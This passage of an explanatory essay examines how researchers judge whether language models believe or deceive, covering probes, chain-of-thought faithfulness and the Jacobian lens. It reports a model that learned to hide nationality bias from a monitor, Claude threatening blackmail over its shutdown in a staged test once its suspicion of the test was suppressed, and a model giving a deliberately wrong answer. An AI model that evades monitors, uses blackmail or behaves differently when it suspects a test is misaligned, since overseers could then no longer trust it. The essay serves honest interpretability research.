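Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether they were likely to encounter MASK prompts in real use. All except Gemma rated most groups of these prompts much less plausible than prompts written by real users. When asked to guess the job of the person who wrote a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered that it was an AI safety researcher. But the researchers acknowledge that asking about realism may lead a model to make a judgment it hadn't made while playing the role.

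In other cases, a prompt seems to change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then had great difficulty getting it to say that it wasn't. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have this effect. When Gemini was playing one of the MASK characters, one message telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain statement "You are Qwen" probably changes the model's belief about itself, so its answer is mistaken but honest.

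Similarly, suppose Ana's assistant tells her in one conversation that she will miss her train because of the snow. In another, the bus company has written in the assistant's instructions that the pass is clear, and the assistant tells her she will catch the train. The answers contradict each other, but the assistant may simply have believed the bus company.

An observer would normally settle this by asking the assistant more questions in the second conversation. But if it is keeping up a lie there, its other answers may be lies too. She then has to rely on what it says in other conversations, where it may believe something else.

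### Reflex or strategy

Even a system that says something it knows is false may not be trying to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues focus mainly on strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. System D's "I don't know" misrepresents what it has derived, but the program is only following an instruction about step counts and has no view about what Ana will think.

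Smith and colleagues compare this with animal behaviour. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play misleads its owner, but it may simply have learned that whining gets it into the garden. If it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical, that suggests a habit. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to believe, and would play differently if he expected something else.

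An observer can look for the same difference in a language model by changing what the model is told about its listener. Suppose Ana's assistant hides delays from passengers who could claim a refund. If it discloses a delay to passengers who say they have seen it on the departure board, it seems to be taking account of what they believe. If it hides the delay from them too, it may just have learned to avoid the subject.

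Test results can be hard to interpret. In one test that Smith and colleagues describe, a user asks a multiple-choice question, claims that the correct answer would help him build a weapon, and tells the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose. It doesn't seem to have been trying to fool the user. It may have been combining its usual refusal with the instruction to give a letter, or been unable to conceal a deception.

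An observer can at least guess at an animal's motive, since animals mostly want food, safety and mates. Smith and colleagues point out that a language model's goals are as uncertain as its beliefs. In an ordinary conversation, the model also only produces text, so an observer has nothing like Ana's seat to compare with its words.

### Written reasoning

A chain of thought may show why a model gave a particular answer. If it contains "so she misses the train, but I shouldn't tell her", the model has evidently derived the conclusion and decided to withhold it. Smith and colleagues accept that statements like this are usually conclusive. A chain of thought without one is much less conclusive, because the text may leave out what determined the answer. Smith and colleagues cite 2025 work by Arcuschin and colleagues as evidence that chains of thought are not always faithful in this sense.

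An experimenter can test for such omissions by adding something to the prompt and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it when the answer changes. Suppose the remark "the stationmaster thinks she'll make it" changes the assistant's answer in 40 out of 100 cases, but the assistant mentions the stationmaster in only 10 of those 40. In the other 30, its stated reasons leave out the remark that changed the answer. The written steps may still have contributed to the answer. For example, the remark could have led the assistant to give less weight to the road report.

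Training can also teach a model to leave out relevant information. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues (2025) in which a model summarised loan applications and another instance used the summaries to make decisions. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. An observer who read the summaries would find reasons for each decision but no mention of nationality. Smith and colleagues can't tell whether the model was concealing its reason or had only picked up a habit of criticising some applicants.

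Researchers can also change a model's internal activity instead of the prompt, as Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have blackmailed an executive who planned to shut it down, but it never did. The researchers found that internal patterns associated with the words "fake" and "fictional" were present before it wrote anything. When they turned off these patterns and others like them, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Its suspicion that the scenario was staged therefore seems to partly explain its good behaviour. Someone who saw only that it hadn't blackmailed anyone could easily have attributed this to its principles.

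Reading chains of thought can still be a useful way to monitor models, since they often write out complicated plans.

### What a probe detects

A probe is a separate classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Researchers run many true and false sentences through the model, record the activations, and train the probe to tell from these alone which sentences are true. They can then use it on sentences whose truth they don't know.

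Suppose the activations for each sentence were two numbers instead of thousands. If they average (4, 1) for true sentences and (2, 1) for false ones, the difference between the averages is (2, 0). A simple probe scores a new sentence by how far its activations lie in that direction, so it would classify (5, 3) as true and (1, 3) as false.

Such a probe may have found something that merely coincides with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that the true sentences in a usable data set also share other properties, such as being easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. In earlier work, they tested probes whose training data contained sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to 40–60% once they added negations like "Paris is not the capital of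 France".

An observer of Ana's assistant could make the same mistake. If all the true sentences used to train the observer's probe reported delays and all the false ones said that services were on time, the probe might learn to detect bad news. It would then classify "Ana misses her train" as true even if the assistant had never worked this out.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for treating an internal representation as a belief:

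- **Accuracy:** what researchers read from it is mostly true on questions that the model should be able to get right.
- **Coherence:** the readings are logically consistent, don't depend on wording, and extend to combinations of sentences, such as those with "and".
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model uses it as one would use a belief to determine its output.

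A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and they don't think any single standard is enough to identify belief. For example, a representation that tracks "most Westerners believe this" could be fairly coherent without being what the model believes. On uniformity, they cite some evidence that models represent truth differently in positive and negative sentences, even when both are about cities.

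To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers can alter it and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If changing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false makes it recommend a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation. They add that a deceptive model would also do better with true beliefs, so researchers can't test for use just by checking whether the model becomes more truthful.

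The coherence standard can mislead when a system's reasoning is limited. A probe that classified p2 and the rule p2→p3 as true but gave no clear result for p3 might look unreliable, although this is the right result for System A. An observer who rejected every such probe would be assuming that the system believes the consequences of its beliefs.

A probe can also give the model a chance to reason. To obtain activations for "Ana misses her train", the observer has to run that sentence through the model, which may work out during this pass whether the sentence is true. A positive result then shows that the model can recognise the conclusion when presented with it, but the model may not have drawn that conclusion before.

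### Denials of sentience

In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) used probes to investigate whether models are sincere when they deny being sentient. They tested Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters. They asked 51 general questions, such as whether it is true that "you have subjective experiences", in versions about the model itself, language models in general, and humans.

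They trained three kinds of probe on questions with known answers. To separate what a model believes from what it is about to say, they repeated the questions with instructions to always answer "yes" or always answer "no". They also asked whether the model had knowledge of subjects such as making weapons, assuming it did but had learned to deny it.

Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B gave "yes" an average probability of 97% for questions about humans and 12% for questions about itself. The probe based on logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, gave 98% and 7%. The results for Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-OSS-20B were similar. Kaiser and Enderby report no reliable evidence that the models believe they are sentient.

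The three probes didn't always agree. When Qwen had to answer "yes" to everything, the logistic regression probe's score for Qwen being sentient stayed below 25%, but the score from a probe based on the difference between averages rose from about 15% to 79%. That probe and the third one also tended to give low scores to both "you are conscious" and "you are not conscious", which is incoherent. Kaiser and Enderby rely on the logistic regression probe, partly because it was more accurate on questions with known answers.

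Their best evidence that this probe detects insincerity comes from a new set of knowledge questions about subjects such as fraud and hacking. Qwen denied having the knowledge, but the probe gave probabilities close to 100% that Qwen had it. However, the example questions in this set and in the training set share the wording "you have knowledge about how", and the researchers assumed that the true answer was always "yes". The probe may therefore have learned to respond to the wording. But when they trained it on general facts about animals and cities instead, it still gave only a 6% probability that Qwen was sentient.

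Kaiser and Enderby think their method meets the standards of accuracy and use, and partly meets the standard of coherence. For use, they point out that the probe can detect lies and that its results stay stable when the model has to give false answers. This suggests the probe measures something other than the next word, but not that the model uses what the probe has found. To show that it does, they would have to alter the representation and observe a suitable change in the model's answers.

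Written reasoning helped explain one odd result. On average, GPT-OSS-20B gave a 56% probability that it had senses such as hearing and touch, but only 4% that language models in general had them. The chains of thought indicated that models often took "you" to mean the user. In those cases, a probe could correctly classify a "yes" as sincere even though the model was answering about the user's senses.

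Altering a model to make it more honest might also change what it believes. In a 2025 study, Berg and colleagues suppressed internal features associated with deception and role-play in a Llama model, which then claimed to be conscious more often. Its earlier denials might have been lies, but Kaiser and Enderby suggest that the intervention may instead have given the model a new belief, much as the prompt about Qwen seems to have done to Gemini.

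### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) took a different approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for internal patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from the question of how a small change at one layer affects the last layer:

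*J = the average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_layer,t*

Here h_layer,t is the activations at a given layer and position t in the text, and h_final,t′ is the activations at the last layer, at position t or later. The average covers a thousand prompts, so that J captures what a pattern generally leads the model to output. Multiplying activations by J, then applying the model's usual final step, gives a ranked list of words. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that a few such word patterns can account for. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations.

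The researchers asked models to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the list at the middle layers, although the model answered only "8". When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 questions of this kind, swapping the intermediate step produced the matching answer 70% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. This is better evidence that a model uses the intermediate step than a probe's accuracy is, because changing the step also changed the rest of the calculation.

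An observer could use the method to tell whether a model has drawn a conclusion silently or hasn't drawn it at all. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed Opus 4.5 reaching 21, then 42, then 49 at successive layers, although Opus wrote no steps. If Opus had answered "I don't know" while 49 was at the top of the lens's list, it would have looked more like System D than System A.

The lens can also miss information that a model is using. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of a certain length. When the model continued a passage, it broke its lines at about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When they asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the model answered 46. Replacing the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties changed this answer to 65 but had no effect on where the model broke its lines. So the observer shouldn't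 take the absence of a word from the list as evidence that the model has no information about line length.

The presence of a word also doesn't show that the model believes anything. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared. For Ana's assistant, the list might contain "train", "late" and "miss" whether the assistant had concluded that she would miss her train or was only considering whether she might.

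The lens might help identify role-play, since Anthropic reports that "fictional" and "disclaimer" appear when Claude plays another character. But "fictional" also appeared in the blackmail scenario, where Claude suspected the situation was staged. An observer who saw "fictional" would still have to work out whether the model was playing a part or doubted that what it had read was real.

### A belief that no answer would express

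Suppose Ana's assistant can write only one word, and no one-word answer would reveal that it had worked out p3. Could an observer with access to its activations still show that it believes p3?

The spider example supports answering "yes". The model's one-word answer doesn't mention the animal, but the swap shows that the model had identified it and was using the result. If a representation of p3 met Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards, the observer would have similar evidence about the train. System D is an even clearer case. Its designer can find p3 in its memory and see the system release Ana's seat, even though it will never affirm p3 unless someone tells it more. Jago's principle allows the designer to attribute p3 to System D because it excludes only beliefs that a system can't assent to because of its cognitive limits. System D has the resources to assent to p3 but is instructed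 not to.

The case for "no" is that all this evidence depends on effects an observer could see from outside. The same model could say "spider" in one word if someone asked which animal spins webs. The Jacobian lens finds only patterns that tend to make a model say something, so it isn't designed to find a belief that no output could express. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use also requires an effect on output. If a conclusion made no difference to anything a system said or did within its budget, calling it a belief would not help us predict anything.

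The evidence supports "yes" if "output" means only answers to questions about p3, since a conclusion can affect other behaviour without the system ever stating it. If "output" covers everything the system does, the dispute is about what a belief is. Suppose the assistant completes the derivation of p3 only in its last layer, in a form that doesn't affect the word it is about to write. Later forward passes can't read the result, so it will never influence anything. A representationalist could say that the assistant briefly believed that Ana would miss her train. Most interpretationists would disagree, because they judge beliefs by how well they predict behaviour. Smith and colleagues judge beliefs the same way but allow that an explicit representation might be enough.
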